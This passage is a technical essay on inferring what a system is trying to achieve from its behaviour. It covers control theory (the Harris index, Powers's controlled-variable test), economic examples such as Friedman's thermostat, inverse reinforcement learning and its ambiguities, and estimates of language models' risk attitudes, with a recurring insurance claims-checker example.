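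With no control (u = 0), the variance of x settles at V = 1/(1 − a²), the solution of V = a²V + 1. For a = 0.9, the variance is 5.26 and successive hours have a correlation of 0.9, so a cold hour usually follows another cold hour.

A controller chooses u(t) after measuring x(t) but before w(t+1) happens. Since w is independent of everything that came before,

Var x(t+1) = Var(a·x(t) + u(t)) + 1

The first term can't be less than zero, and u = −a·x makes it zero, so no controller can do better. The equation then reduces to x(t+1) = w(t+1), so the temperature varies with no pattern. The heater's adjustments look random too, because each is −0.9 times the previous surprise.

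| Control rule | Variance of temperature | Correlation between successive hours | Variance of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | 5.26 | 0.9 | 0 |
| u = −0.5x | 1.19 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| u = −0.9x | 1.00 | 0 | 0.81 |

Patternless outcomes are evidence of control only if the quantity would have been predictable without it. Rolls of a die are independent even though nothing controls them. Their a is 0, and the best control is to do nothing. The observer must therefore estimate a from another source, such as a week when the heater was broken or a similar room without one. If the unheated room has a correlation of 0.9 and 100 hourly readings from the heated room show a correlation near zero, luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference, because the standard error is only about 0.1.

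A leftover pattern doesn't rule out control either. The middle row of the table describes a cautious heater that allows 19% more variance than the minimum but makes much smaller adjustments. This can be sensible because minimising the variance may require unacceptably large changes in the controller's action, as Harris and Seppala point out in *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques*.

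Delays also leave a pattern in the readings. If the heat takes an extra hour to arrive, each surprise carries over into the following hour before the heater can counter it. The best possible result is then x(t+2) = w(t+2) + 0.9w(t+1), which has a variance of 1.81 and a correlation of about 0.50 between successive hours. Readings two or more hours apart are still uncorrelated. In general, under the best control, readings separated by at least the delay are uncorrelated. An observer who doesn't know the delay could mistake the best possible controller for a mediocre one.

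Engineers use this minimum variance to grade industrial controllers. In 1989, Thomas Harris showed how to estimate it from a plant's routine records, provided the delay is known. Feedback cannot counter a surprise until the delay has passed, so the unavoidable variance can be estimated from the records whether the controller is good or bad. The Harris index is the actual variance divided by the minimum. For the room with no extra delay, it is 5.26 without control, 1.19 with the cautious heater and 1 with the best one. If the index is near 1 and there is still too much variation, the plant itself must change, since retuning the controller won't help.

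An observer who doesn't know a system's objective could calculate the index for several quantities and treat those that score near 1 as candidates. Dice would also score 1, so the observer still needs evidence that each candidate would have been predictable if left alone.

### Friedman's thermostat

Control also misleads anyone who infers causes from correlations. Suppose a house stays 2°C warmer than the air outside for each unit of fuel its furnace burns per hour, and a thermostat holds the house at 20°C. The furnace burns 5 units an hour when it is 10°C outside, 10 units at 0°C and 15 units at −10°C. The indoor temperature hardly changes, and its small changes have almost no correlation with the fuel or the weather. Someone who knew nothing about heating might conclude that cold weather makes furnaces burn fuel, and that neither the fuel nor the weather affects the indoor temperature.

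Economists call this Friedman's thermostat. *The Fed's Thermostat* (Friedman, 2003) compares American inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to the temperature of the same room with a reasonably good one. Between 1988 and 1997, when each dollar changed hands more and more often, the Federal Reserve held the growth of the money supply to 3.2% a year. When the trend reversed, it raised growth to 7.5%. Inflation stayed low throughout, so anyone who compared only money growth and inflation could have concluded that money has no effect on prices.

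The economist Nick Rowe gave a more general version in a blog post quoted by The American Prospect. A passenger watches a skilled driver hold a constant speed over hills, and infers that neither the accelerator nor the hills affect the speed. A regression on both can't separate their effects, because the pedal moves exactly in step with the slope. Watching a worse driver can also mislead. If he presses too gently on the way up, the car slows while the pedal is down, and the passenger may conclude that the accelerator slows the car.

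*When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) measures the effect in a simulated controller with a smoothly varying random disturbance. The controller's output had a correlation of 0.002 with the variable it controlled and −0.999 with the disturbance, although the disturbance could affect the controller only through that variable. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. Many methods for inferring causes from correlations assume that a cause and its effect will be correlated unless several influences happen to cancel out, and a controller cancels them systematically.

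The best predictor of a system's actions may therefore be a disturbance, and the quantity the system controls may barely predict them. An observer who searches the claims checker's log for predictors of its checks might find the number of investigators on duty and overlook a queue of cases that the program keeps at a constant length.

### Inferring a target from the misses

Researchers can't disturb a national economy just to see how its central bank responds. In *Identifying A Policymaker's Target*, Rowe and Yetman (2001) instead inferred the target from the unpredictability of the bank's misses. If a bank is aiming for 2% inflation and its interest rate changes take eight quarters to affect inflation, then nothing it knew eight quarters ago should predict how far inflation now is from 2%, because the bank could have used that information to get closer.

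Rowe and Yetman applied this to the Bank of Canada, which announced its first inflation targets in February 1991. For each candidate target, they tested whether earlier inflation, output growth, money growth and interest rates predicted how far inflation missed it. They could reject a constant target of 2% for the whole period from 1971 to early 2001. When they let the data determine when the target changed, they got three periods, with estimated targets of 8.12% until the end of 1982, 4.11% until early 1991 and 1.61% after that. The second change came within a few months of the announcement. Misses from the announced targets were also unpredictable, so they concluded that the Bank had done what it said it would.

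The 8.12% figure exposes a weakness in the method, because it is hard to believe that the Bank wanted prices to rise by 8% a year. The method picks the constant that best fits the period and counts it as a target if the misses look unpredictable. But the misses could look unpredictable simply because 47 quarters are too few to detect a pattern. The result for the 1990s is more convincing, because the Bank had published its targets, so there was no need to infer them from the data.

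The test also assumes that the Bank has a single target, understands the economy and makes the best use of its information, and that the observer uses the right delay. If the misses are predictable, any of these assumptions could be wrong. Rowe's later paper, *How to Improve Inflation Targeting at the Bank of Canada*, takes the 2% target as given and treats any predictable misses as evidence of systematic errors in monetary policy. An observer who knows neither the target nor the Bank's competence can't tell from a predictable miss whether the Bank made an error or was aiming at a different target.

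### Powers's test for the controlled variable

When the observer can intervene, there is a more direct method. Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, a series for the computing magazine *BYTE*, set out a test for the controlled variable. Its main steps are:

1. Guess a variable that the system may be controlling.
2. Predict how far a disturbance would move it if nothing opposed the disturbance.
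3. Apply disturbances of different sizes, in both directions.
4. Compare the actual movement with the prediction. If they are about the same, the system isn't controlling that variable, so try another.
5. If the movement is much smaller, find out what is opposing the disturbance and how the system senses the variable. Block the sensor. If control doesn't fail, it was the wrong sensor.

The observer should look for something that the claims checker's decisions keep steady. Suppose that 100 claims arrive each day, the program sends 30 to investigators, and the investigators close 30 cases. About 40 cases are waiting at any time. The program may always send 30% of claims, or it may be adjusting how many it sends to hold the queue at 40. In an ordinary week, both would produce the same log.

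Then flu keeps a third of the investigators at home for five working days, and the rest close only 20 cases a day. If the program kept sending 30 a day, the queue would grow by 10 a day and reach 90. It reaches only 44 because, according to the log, the program sends 104 cases that week instead of the usual 150. This cancels 46 of the 50 extra cases, or 92% of the disturbance, so a fixed 30% rate is no longer a plausible explanation.

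The results fit a program that controls the queue's length much better than one that controls how long cases wait. With 40 cases in the queue and 30 closed each day, a new case waits about a day and a third. To keep that wait the same when investigators closed only 20 a day, the program would have had to let the queue shrink to about 27 cases, but the queue grew slightly.

The observer could also try the opposite disturbance by asking the insurer to remove 20 cases from the queue. A program that only avoids long queues should not react, but one with a target of 40 will send extra cases until it has replaced them. The observer could then ask the insurer to freeze the program's reading of the queue length at 40. If the program depends on that reading, the real queue should grow during the next flu outbreak.

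Control of the queue might explain why the observer found no pattern in the choice of claims. If the program only has to keep 40 cases waiting, it can choose among claims for cracked windscreens at random. The observer could then predict a lot about its objective from the total number of claims chosen, but nothing from which ones were chosen.

Powers demonstrated the idea with a person. Three cursors drift left and right across a screen, each pushed by its own slow disturbance, and one handle moves them all. If H is the position of the handle and D₁, D₂ and D₃ are the disturbances, the cursors' positions are

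C₁ = D₁ + H, C₂ = D₂ − H, C₃ = D₃ + H

The subject secretly picks a cursor and tries to hold it still for about a minute. To hold the third cursor at the centre, the subject must keep H equal to −D₃, so the handle's movements mirror a disturbance the subject cannot see. In a typical run, according to Powers, the handle's position correlated at about 0.1 with the chosen cursor's position and at about 0.995 with the disturbance acting on that cursor. The other two cursors kept wandering, so the recordings were enough to identify the chosen one. The figures come from a demonstration that Powers invited readers to repeat at home, but the arithmetic guarantees the pattern whenever someone controls a cursor well.

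The subject could also choose to keep the first two cursors level with each other. The handle would then follow (D₂ − D₁)/2, and both cursors would drift together at (D₁ + D₂)/2. An observer who tested the cursors one at a time would find that neither was controlled, because the controlled variable is the distance between them. The subject could also make a cursor swing slowly from side to side, cancelling any disturbance to the swing. In that case, the system holds steady the difference between the cursor's position and a moving target.

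### Changing what actions do

Powers's test disturbs a variable without changing how the system can affect it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes changing the effects of the system's actions instead, and counts the system as an agent if it would then switch to another policy. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as a valve would, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

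Their main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and goes left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on its chosen side only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. A mouse that always goes right might want cheese, or might just have a habit of turning right. To find out, the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that wants cheese will switch to the left. It will also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so slippery that it usually slides the opposite way.

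These changes show that the mouse responds to both the cheese and the ice, but not which of them matters for its own sake. To find out, Kenton and colleagues cut the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, so that the mouse gets cheese with the same probability wherever it ends up. A mouse that only wants cheese will then stop reacting to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The experimenter should also cut the link between the mouse's choice and its position. If the mouse still changes its choice when the cheese moves, even though the choice no longer affects anything, it wasn't choosing for the sake of the cheese.

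This could settle whether the claims checker keeps 40 cases waiting only so that the investigators always have something to do, which Powers's test leaves open. The insurer could break the link between the queue and the investigators' workload by giving them other work whenever the queue is empty. If the program still keeps 40 cases waiting, the queue itself seems to be the objective, but if it lets the queue shrink, the queue was a means of keeping the investigators busy.

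The program can respond to the change only if it learns of it, and a program with fixed rules never will. Kenton and colleagues therefore accept that an ordinary thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep switching it on in a cold room and make the room colder. But engineers who knew about the cooler would have designed a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The same applies to most systems that learn from rewards and then stop learning. The finished system can't adapt, but training would have produced a different system if the system's actions had led to different effects.

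A thermostat can therefore pass Powers's test and fail this one. Powers's test reveals the predictive objective, which is enough to predict what this thermostat will do in this house. The test that includes the design process reveals more about the intended or specified objective, and helps predict what the engineers would build for a different house. To apply this second test to a claims checker with fixed rules, the observer would have to ask what program the insurer would install once the investigators had other work.

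*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), by contrast, ignores how a system came about. It examines whether one can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs within a POMDP, a decision problem where some facts are hidden. Even a machine with no outputs can have such an interpretation, in which its "actions" affect only an imagined world, so the interpretation is a poor guide to what the machine keeps steady in the real one.

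Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies every decision and objective correctly, but only under strong assumptions. Agents must choose the best policy after every change, and must not switch between equally good policies without a reason. The experimenter must be able to make each quantity depend in any way on the quantities that influence it. The simplest version is also laborious. To find what affects one quantity, the experimenter sets all the others to every possible combination of values. With ten yes-or-no quantities, that means 512 combinations for each, or 5,120 in total. Faster methods exist, and experiments on software can be cheap, but nobody could do this to an insurer's whole business. Trying a few well-chosen changes is more realistic, but the results are no longer guaranteed to be correct.

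### When steadiness misleads

Some quantities are steady only because nothing disturbs them. The temperature deep in a cave barely changes all year, so a thermostat installed there might never switch on. If the number of claims and the number of investigators had stayed the same for five years, nobody could have told from the log whether the program was controlling the queue or checking 30% of claims, and the flu week would be more informative than all five years.

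Steadiness under pressure isn't proof of control either. In Powers's main example, someone pushes a statue and it barely tilts, perhaps because of an iron rod behind it. Kennaway compares a controller with a ball in a bowl. A steady push holds the ball a little way up the side, and the opposing force is proportional to the displacement. By contrast, his simulated controller brings its variable back to the target while the disturbance is still acting, and it needs a source of energy, which the bowl doesn't. Some real controllers leave a small error, as the ball does, so the observer should still look for a sensor and block it.

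A system that controls one quantity often holds others steady as a side effect. In Powers's example, the motors in the statue's base tilt to counter each push, using strain gauges that measure where the weight presses on the base. An observer will naturally assume that the motors control the statue's angle, which is only a related quantity. A disturbance that affects two such quantities differently can show which one the system controls. Suppose the insurer's queue holds 40 cases with an average claim of £1,000, for a total of £40,000. The program may be controlling the number of cases or their total value. If a hailstorm raises the average claim to £2,000, a program that controls the number will keep 40 cases waiting, worth £80,000, while one that controls the total value will cut the queue to 20.

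A disturbance can also be too large for the system to oppose. If the furnace in the earlier example can burn no more than 15 units of fuel an hour, the house will cool to 10°C when it is −20°C outside. In weather that cold, the indoor temperature falls by a degree for every degree the outdoor temperature falls, just as it would without a thermostat. Rowe gives the example of a very steep hill, where the car slows down even though the driver has the pedal on the floor. The pedal's position is a sign that the driver is trying to keep up the speed but the car doesn't have enough power.

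The observer should therefore record what the system does as well as what happens to the variable. If managers add 100 old cases to the claims checker's queue, the program can only respond by not sending new ones. The investigators close 30 cases that day, so 70 of the extra 100 remain that evening, and the program seems to have mostly failed to control the queue. But its checks have dropped from 30 a day to none, which is strong evidence that it responds to the queue. Adding 20 cases would have been a better test, because the program could have cancelled the whole disturbance within a day.

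## Working out which objective best explains noisy choices

A disturbance can show that the claims checker keeps 40 cases waiting, but not how strongly its objective favours one action over another. An observer with a noise model can infer that from how often the checker chooses each action. The calculations below recover a predictive objective and assume that the noise model is correct, because an observer can infer much less from behaviour alone.

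### Boltzmann choice

In Boltzmann choice, a system takes action a with probability

P(a) = exp(β·U(a)) / Σ_b exp(β·U(b))

where U(a) is the action's utility and β sets how reliably the system picks the best action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action wins nearly every time. Suppose β is 0.01 per pound. If checking a claim is worth £10 more than passing it, the claims checker checks 52% of such claims. If it is worth £100 more, the figure is 73%, and at £300 it is 95%.

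The psychologist Duncan Luce arrived at a rule of this form in 1959, by assuming that the relative odds of two options don't depend on what else is on offer. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden derived it from a random utility model, in which people always choose the best option but its utility includes a part that the observer can't see. For two options, the person picks the first if

U₁ + e₁ > U₂ + e₂

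where e₁ and e₂ are the unseen parts. If these are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a long right tail), the probability of this is 1 / (1 + exp(−(U₁ − U₂))), which is Boltzmann choice with β = 1.

The same formula therefore describes a program that makes mistakes, a program that makes none but uses details missing from the log, and a program whose objective includes a bonus for varying its actions. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the model with unseen details and the model with the bonus predict exactly the same behaviour, so an observer cannot distinguish them from any log. An observer who could resubmit an identical claim, including its hidden details, might be able to.

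### Log-odds measure utility differences

Dividing the probability of checking by the probability of passing, and taking the natural logarithm, gives

log [P(check) / P(pass)] = β·[U(check) − U(pass)]

The left side is the log-odds of a check, which the observer can estimate from the log. The right side is β times the difference in utility.

One version of the claims checker checks 60% of large claims and 20% of small ones. The log-odds of checking are log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for large claims and log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 for small ones. Checking is therefore better than passing for a large claim and worse for a small one, and the disadvantage is about 3.4 times the advantage, whatever β is.

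To convert these figures into pounds, the observer needs a change whose value is known. Suppose investigators raise their fee by £40 and the program's objective counts fees pound for pound. If checks on large claims then fall from 60% to 50%, the log-odds have dropped by about 0.4, so β is about 0.01 per pound. Before the increase, checking a large claim was therefore worth about £41 more than passing it, and checking a small one was worth about £139 less. The model also predicts that checks on small claims will fall from 20% to about 14%, which the observer can test.

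A program that never erred would check every large claim and pass every small one, whether checking a large claim gained £1 or £10,000. Its log would therefore show which action it preferred, but not how strongly. Under Boltzmann choice, a program errs less often when an error would lose more, so its error rate indicates the strength of its preference.

The observer needs to see enough errors, though. The standard error of an estimated log-odds is 1/√(n·p·(1 − p)), where n is the number of claims and p is the check rate. With 25 large claims and a check rate of 60%, the standard error is 0.41, as big as the estimate itself. With 2,500 claims, it is 0.04. If the program erred on one claim in 10,000, the observer would need a log of many tens of thousands of similar claims to measure the preference at all.

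### Comparing two objectives

The observer can also write down candidate objectives and ask which one makes the log more probable. Bayes' rule states how much the log should change the odds between two candidates:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(log | first) / P(log | second)

Suppose the first candidate objective depends on claim size and, with Boltzmann errors, implies that the program checks 60% of large claims and 20% of small ones. The second does not depend on size and implies a 30% check rate for both. In a log of 100 claims, the program checked 15 of the 25 large claims and 15 of the 75 small ones. The overall rate is 30%, as both candidates predict.

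| Claims | Number | Probability if sensitive | Probability if blind | Contribution to log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, checked | 15 | 0.6 | 0.3 | +10.40 |
| Large, passed | 10 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −5.60 |
| Small, checked | 15 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −6.08 |
| Small, passed | 60 | 0.8 | 0.7 | +8.01 |

The contributions add up to 6.73 nats, or about 0.067 per claim (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms). Since exp(6.73) is about 840, the logged outcomes are about 840 times as likely under the size-sensitive objective as under the size-blind one. An observer who had thought the size-blind objective 100 times as likely would now think the size-sensitive one about 8 times as likely.

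A real log would not match the 60% and 20% rates exactly, as this one does. Among logs of 100 claims from the same program, the total has a standard deviation of about 3.7 nats, so a ratio of 20 to 1 or 30,000 to 1 would not be unusual. Bayes' rule also ranks only the candidates that the observer thought of. If the program really responds to missing receipts, which happen to be more common on large claims, and the observer has not considered that possibility, sensitivity to size will still rank highest.

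Now suppose the observer believes that the program errs as an epsilon-greedy learner does, at a constant rate of, say, 30% whatever the stakes. The objective then determines only which action is better for each kind of claim. Under the sensitive objective, checking is better for large claims and passing is better for small ones, while under the blind objective, passing is better for both. The objectives agree about small claims, so those 75 decisions don't help distinguish them. The large claims led to 15 checks and 10 passes, which gives a likelihood ratio of (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, in favor of the sensitive objective.

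An observer who assumes constant errors still concludes that claim size matters, but on much weaker evidence and with no idea how much it matters. Under Boltzmann choice, the log implies that checking a large claim is only just worthwhile, so a modest rise in investigators' fees should make it no longer worthwhile. Under constant errors, the same log is consistent with checking being better by any amount.

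The two noise models can lead to different conclusions about whether size matters. Suppose the program had checked 45% of large claims and 20% of small ones. With Boltzmann errors, the log-odds of checking are −0.20 and −1.39, so the objective depends on size. With epsilon-greedy errors, passing is the better action in both groups because the program passes most claims in both. The extra checks on large claims then provide no information about the objective, and the observer needs another explanation for them, perhaps that the designers made the program explore more where claims are large.

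### Inverse reinforcement learning

So far we have treated each decision separately. But if the claims checker sends a case to an investigator today, the queue will be longer tomorrow, and the program may have accounted for that. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour whose consequences extend over many steps.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the classic algorithms in 2000, assuming that the observed policy is optimal. In every situation, the observed action must then lead to at least as much total reward as any alternative. Each comparison gives an inequality that the unknown reward function must satisfy. Many functions satisfy all of these inequalities, including one that gives zero reward for everything and so makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore choose a function under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest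 margin.

That approach suits a system that never makes mistakes. If the claims checker checks one windscreen claim and passes an identical one, the inequalities hold only if the two actions are exactly equally good. Later methods added a noise model. In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir applied Bayes' rule to reward functions, using Boltzmann choice to give the probability of each action. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed the maximum-entropy method, which starts from averages in the observed behaviour, such as the number of checks and the amount of fraud paid per week. Many random policies would produce those averages. The method picks the one with the most entropy, meaning the most unpredictable, to avoid assuming any pattern the averages don't require. In the simplest case, the probability of a sequence of actions then rises exponentially with its total reward.

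In the version that economists and machine-learning researchers now share, the program chooses among actions by Boltzmann choice, but it scores each action by its long-run value Q. If β = 1,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts future rewards. To fit the model, the observer proposes a reward function, solves these equations for Q, calculates how probable the log would be under that function, and adjusts the function to make the log more probable. Economists had used the same model since the 1980s, calling it dynamic discrete choice. John Rust applied it in 1987 to decisions about when to replace bus engines.

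Log-odds now measure differences in Q, which include later consequences. If checking a large claim is worth £41 more overall than passing it, the observer can't tell from that figure whether checking gains £41 at once, or gains £61 at once and costs £20 later by lengthening the queue.

### What stays ambiguous with the right noise model

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for every reward function that fits a policy π exactly under this model. In the notation used here, it is

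r(s, a) = (1/β)·log π(a | s) + f(s) − γ·E[f(s′)]

The observer can estimate π from the log. But f can be any function of the situation (within mild mathematical limits), and β is unknown without evidence from outside the log.

Because β is unknown, the scale of the rewards is ambiguous. Multiplying every reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves the policy unchanged, so a program with small rewards and a high β can behave exactly like one with large rewards and a low β. The ratios between utility differences stay the same, which is why the observer could say that one difference was 3.4 times another.

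The free choice of f is called shaping by a potential function. If r fits the log, then so does

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ·E[Φ(s′)]

for any potential Φ. To see why, let Φ be £5 for each case in the queue, and let γ be 0.99 per claim. While the queue stays at 40, the extra reward is 200 − 0.99 × 200 = £2 per claim. If the program sends a case and the queue grows to 41, it is −£2.95. If an investigator closes a case and the queue falls to 39, it is £6.95. The new reward function seems to penalise the program for adding to the queue and reward it for a closed case. But the term subtracted at each step cancels the one added at the next, once discounted, so the extra rewards have a total value of exactly £200 whatever the program does. They give it no reason to change anything. An observer could therefore describe the same program as indifferent to the queue or as averse to lengthening it.

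The description starts to matter if the insurer changes how the queue works. Suppose it passes every second case to an outside firm, so only half the cases join the queue. A reward function that still charges the program £4.95 for each case sent, the old average effect, now predicts fewer checks than the original function does.

Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 that shaping is the only ambiguity left if β, γ and the workings of the environment are all known. They also showed how to remove it, by assuming that the observer knows the reward for one action in every situation. For the claims checker, this anchor could be a check, at −£80. Under the model,

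V(s) = r(s, check) + γ·E[V(s′)] − (1/β)·log π(check | s)

where s′ is the situation that follows a check. Everything on the right except V is known, and the equation has only one solution. Once the observer has V, the frequency of passes gives the reward for passing.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it doesn't restrict which choices the model can describe. But it is a substantive assumption when an observer is trying to discover a real system's objective. If the claims checker's objective also gives credit for keeping investigators busy, a check isn't worth −£80, and every reward the observer calculates from that figure is wrong too. The anchor also doesn't determine β.

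More elaborate learning methods have the same limit. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains one network to imitate the expert and another to tell the imitation from the original. According to Kang, if training reaches its ideal end point, the second network has recovered only log π(a | s), which the observer could have calculated from the frequencies. Extracting a reward function from it also requires that the reward depend only on the situation, that the next situation be certain given the action, and that the situations be sufficiently connected and covered by the data. The claims checker does not meet the second condition, since nobody knows what claim will arrive next. Belomestny and colleagues instead use a least-squares criterion to pick one reward function from all those that fit. They present it as a representative of the set, which is fair because the data give no reason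 to prefer it to the others.

### Learning from several imperfect systems

An observer may have logs from several versions of a program, each bad in its own way. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the noise model with a limit on how badly each system performs. For a reward function r, a system's loss is

loss = (most reward that any policy could earn) − (reward that this system earns)

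The observer declares an upper bound on each system's loss and rejects every reward function under which any system would exceed its bound.

Suppose two versions of the claims checker each handle theft and windscreen claims. For each kind of claim, checking is either £10 better or £10 worse than not checking, but the observer doesn't know which. Version A checks 90% of theft claims and 50% of windscreen claims, while version B checks 50% of theft claims and 10% of windscreen claims. An audit has established that neither version loses more than £6 on average in total across one theft claim and one windscreen claim.

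| Candidate objective | Loss of version A | Loss of version B |
|---|---|---|
| Check thefts, pass windscreens | £6 | £6 |
| Check both | £6 | £14 |
| Pass both | £14 | £6 |
| Pass thefts, check windscreens | £14 | £14 |

Only the first candidate keeps both versions within their bounds. Neither version is close to optimal, since tossing a coin would lose £10, but each is good at a different task. The versions are equally good overall, so a method that relies on ranking them would learn nothing from this case.

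Kim and colleagues prove that adding a system never enlarges the set of surviving reward functions, provided the earlier bounds stay the same. They also prove that the set can come close to the right one without any near-optimal system if, for every seriously wrong reward function, some system's behaviour rules it out. Maximum-entropy and ranking methods have no such guarantee. In datasets they constructed for a proof, the error of both kinds of method stays above a fixed size, even though the error bound for the new method can be made arbitrarily small. This is partly because likelihood-based methods tend to assign high reward to whatever systems do often, including their common mistakes. These datasets are worst cases, so they don't show how often the older methods go wrong in practice.

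The result depends on the bounds. If the audit had put version A's maximum loss at £5, it would have ruled out every candidate, and the observer would at least have known that something was wrong. A bound of £15 would have ruled out none. The method is also somewhat circular for a system whose objective is secret, because knowing how far a system falls short of its objective usually requires knowing a good deal about that objective. It suits a case where somebody can measure results but can't say what produces them. Even correct bounds can't rule out a reward function that scores every action equally, since no system can lose anything under it.

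### When errors help the observer and when they mislead

If errors reveal strength of preference, a flawed system's objective might be easier to infer than a perfect one's. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this by simulation, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. They built 20 small random environments, each with ten situations and two actions, and 64 possible reward functions. Simulated agents pursued one of these functions, either perfectly or with a bias. Some of the biased agents made Boltzmann errors, some overrated their chance of good outcomes, and some looked only a few steps ahead. Given the type and degree of each agent's bias, an observer used Bayes' rule to infer the reward function from up to 30 steps of behaviour.

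Every type of bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses had at least one setting that made the reward function easier to infer than perfect rationality did. A particular degree of optimism helped most. Extreme settings often made inference worse.

Chan and colleagues prove that the advantage can be arbitrarily large. For example, a program might face a single choice between checking and passing, where checking is better by a whole number of pounds from 1 to 64. A perfect program always checks, so an observer learns nothing about the amount from its behaviour. If the program makes Boltzmann errors, how often it checks depends on the amount, so an observer who knew its policy could work out the amount exactly. But the observer has only a log of decisions, and with β = 0.01 would need hundreds of thousands of them to distinguish £1 from £2.

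In a more natural example, a simulated car has to merge into traffic, and the observer wants to know which of four reward functions it follows. The functions differ in, for example, how much weight they give to speed. When the car plans seven steps ahead, it merges in much the same way under all four. When it plans three or five steps ahead, it drives off the road to overtake if the weight on speed is high enough, and merges otherwise. Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, which is the average of −log(probability given to the true answer), so lower is better. Assigning equal probability to all four functions scores log 4, or about 1.39.

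| Steps planned ahead | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 1.38 |

The observer therefore learned almost nothing from the best planner. It learned more from the short-sighted car because that car's behaviour depended more on its reward function.

All these gains require the right model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the observer assume Boltzmann errors for an agent with a different bias, the results could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the original guess. In one of their examples, an agent walks to a small reward nearby because it doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider a large one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann errors concludes that the two rewards are nearly equal. More data of this kind makes the observer more confident of the wrong answer, which greatly increases the log loss. With two candidate objectives, an even guess has a log loss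 of 0.69, but giving the true one a probability of 5% has a log loss of 3.0.

The model need not be perfect. In many of the simulations, observers who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong degree still did better than those who assumed Boltzmann errors. So did observers who confused two kinds of short-sightedness. For the claims checker, this suggests finding out roughly how the program falls short, for instance whether it ignores costs that arrive after the end of the month, before fitting a precise model.

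### Recovering a utility function that researchers installed

With a language model, the observer can know the noise model exactly. The language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, then draws one with probability proportional to exp(logit/temperature). This is Boltzmann choice, with the logit as the utility and β equal to one divided by the temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used this to estimate the risk attitudes of twelve models that did not reason before answering.

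Each model chose between two investments by producing a single letter, A or B. The prompt gave each investment's expected return μ and the standard deviation σ of its return, both in per cent. Buchanan and Foster assumed the utility function

U = μ − b·(μ² + σ²)

where a larger b means a stronger aversion to risk. The log-odds of choosing A over B should then be

κ·(difference in μ) − κ·b·(difference in μ² + σ²)

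where κ is an unknown scale. A regression estimates the two coefficients, and dividing one by the other gives b without any need to know κ.

For the seven models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster read the logits directly, usually for 680 pairs of investments. For the five closed models, they asked about each of 400 pairs 20 times and estimated the probabilities from the answers. They also presented every pair in both orders, because many models favour a position. If the log-odds of answering A are 2.0 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the investments account for (2.0 − 0.4)/2 = 0.8, and the remaining 1.2 is a preference for the letter A or the first position.

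All twelve models were averse to risk, but b ranged from 0.003 to 0.011, which is wide enough to change decisions. For example, an investment with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30% is better than one with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% only if b is below 7/919, or about 0.0076. Based on the published estimates, and ignoring any effect of position, Qwen 3 14B would choose the riskier investment about 92% of the time and Ministral 3 8B about 42%.

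Buchanan and Foster then tried the method on a model whose utility function they had chosen. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B so that the log-odds of their answers matched those implied by a target value of b. The training also discouraged the copies from favouring a position. After training, they estimated b on pairs that the copies had not seen.

| Target b | Estimated b | Standard error |
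|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

The untrained model's estimate was 0.0091, so the method clearly detected both changes. The predictive objective it recovered was very close to the specified one. The paper claims that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but they are about 4.3 and 3.5 of its reported standard errors from the estimates, well outside those intervals. The differences are small in practical terms, at 13% and 1.3% of the targets.

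The success is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because the training used the method's own utility formula to adjust the same log-odds that the method analyzes. It shows that the copies applied the formula to new pairs and that the regression can recover it, but not that the method would find an objective with a different form or one that a model learned in some other way.

The estimates for untrained models also depend on how the prompt words the question. Buchanan and Foster tried two other wordings with the same pairs of investments:

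| Model | Original wording | Compact list | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

Gemma's figure is fairly stable, but Llama's changed almost as much when the choice was presented as a compact list as when the model was trained to be nearly indifferent to risk. It is hard to call 0.0091 the untrained Llama's attitude to risk when a different layout gives 0.0002. Buchanan and Foster report no such check for the trained copies, so it is unclear whether their new attitude to risk would survive a change of wording. The noise model is exact for each prompt, but the utilities may change from one prompt to the next.

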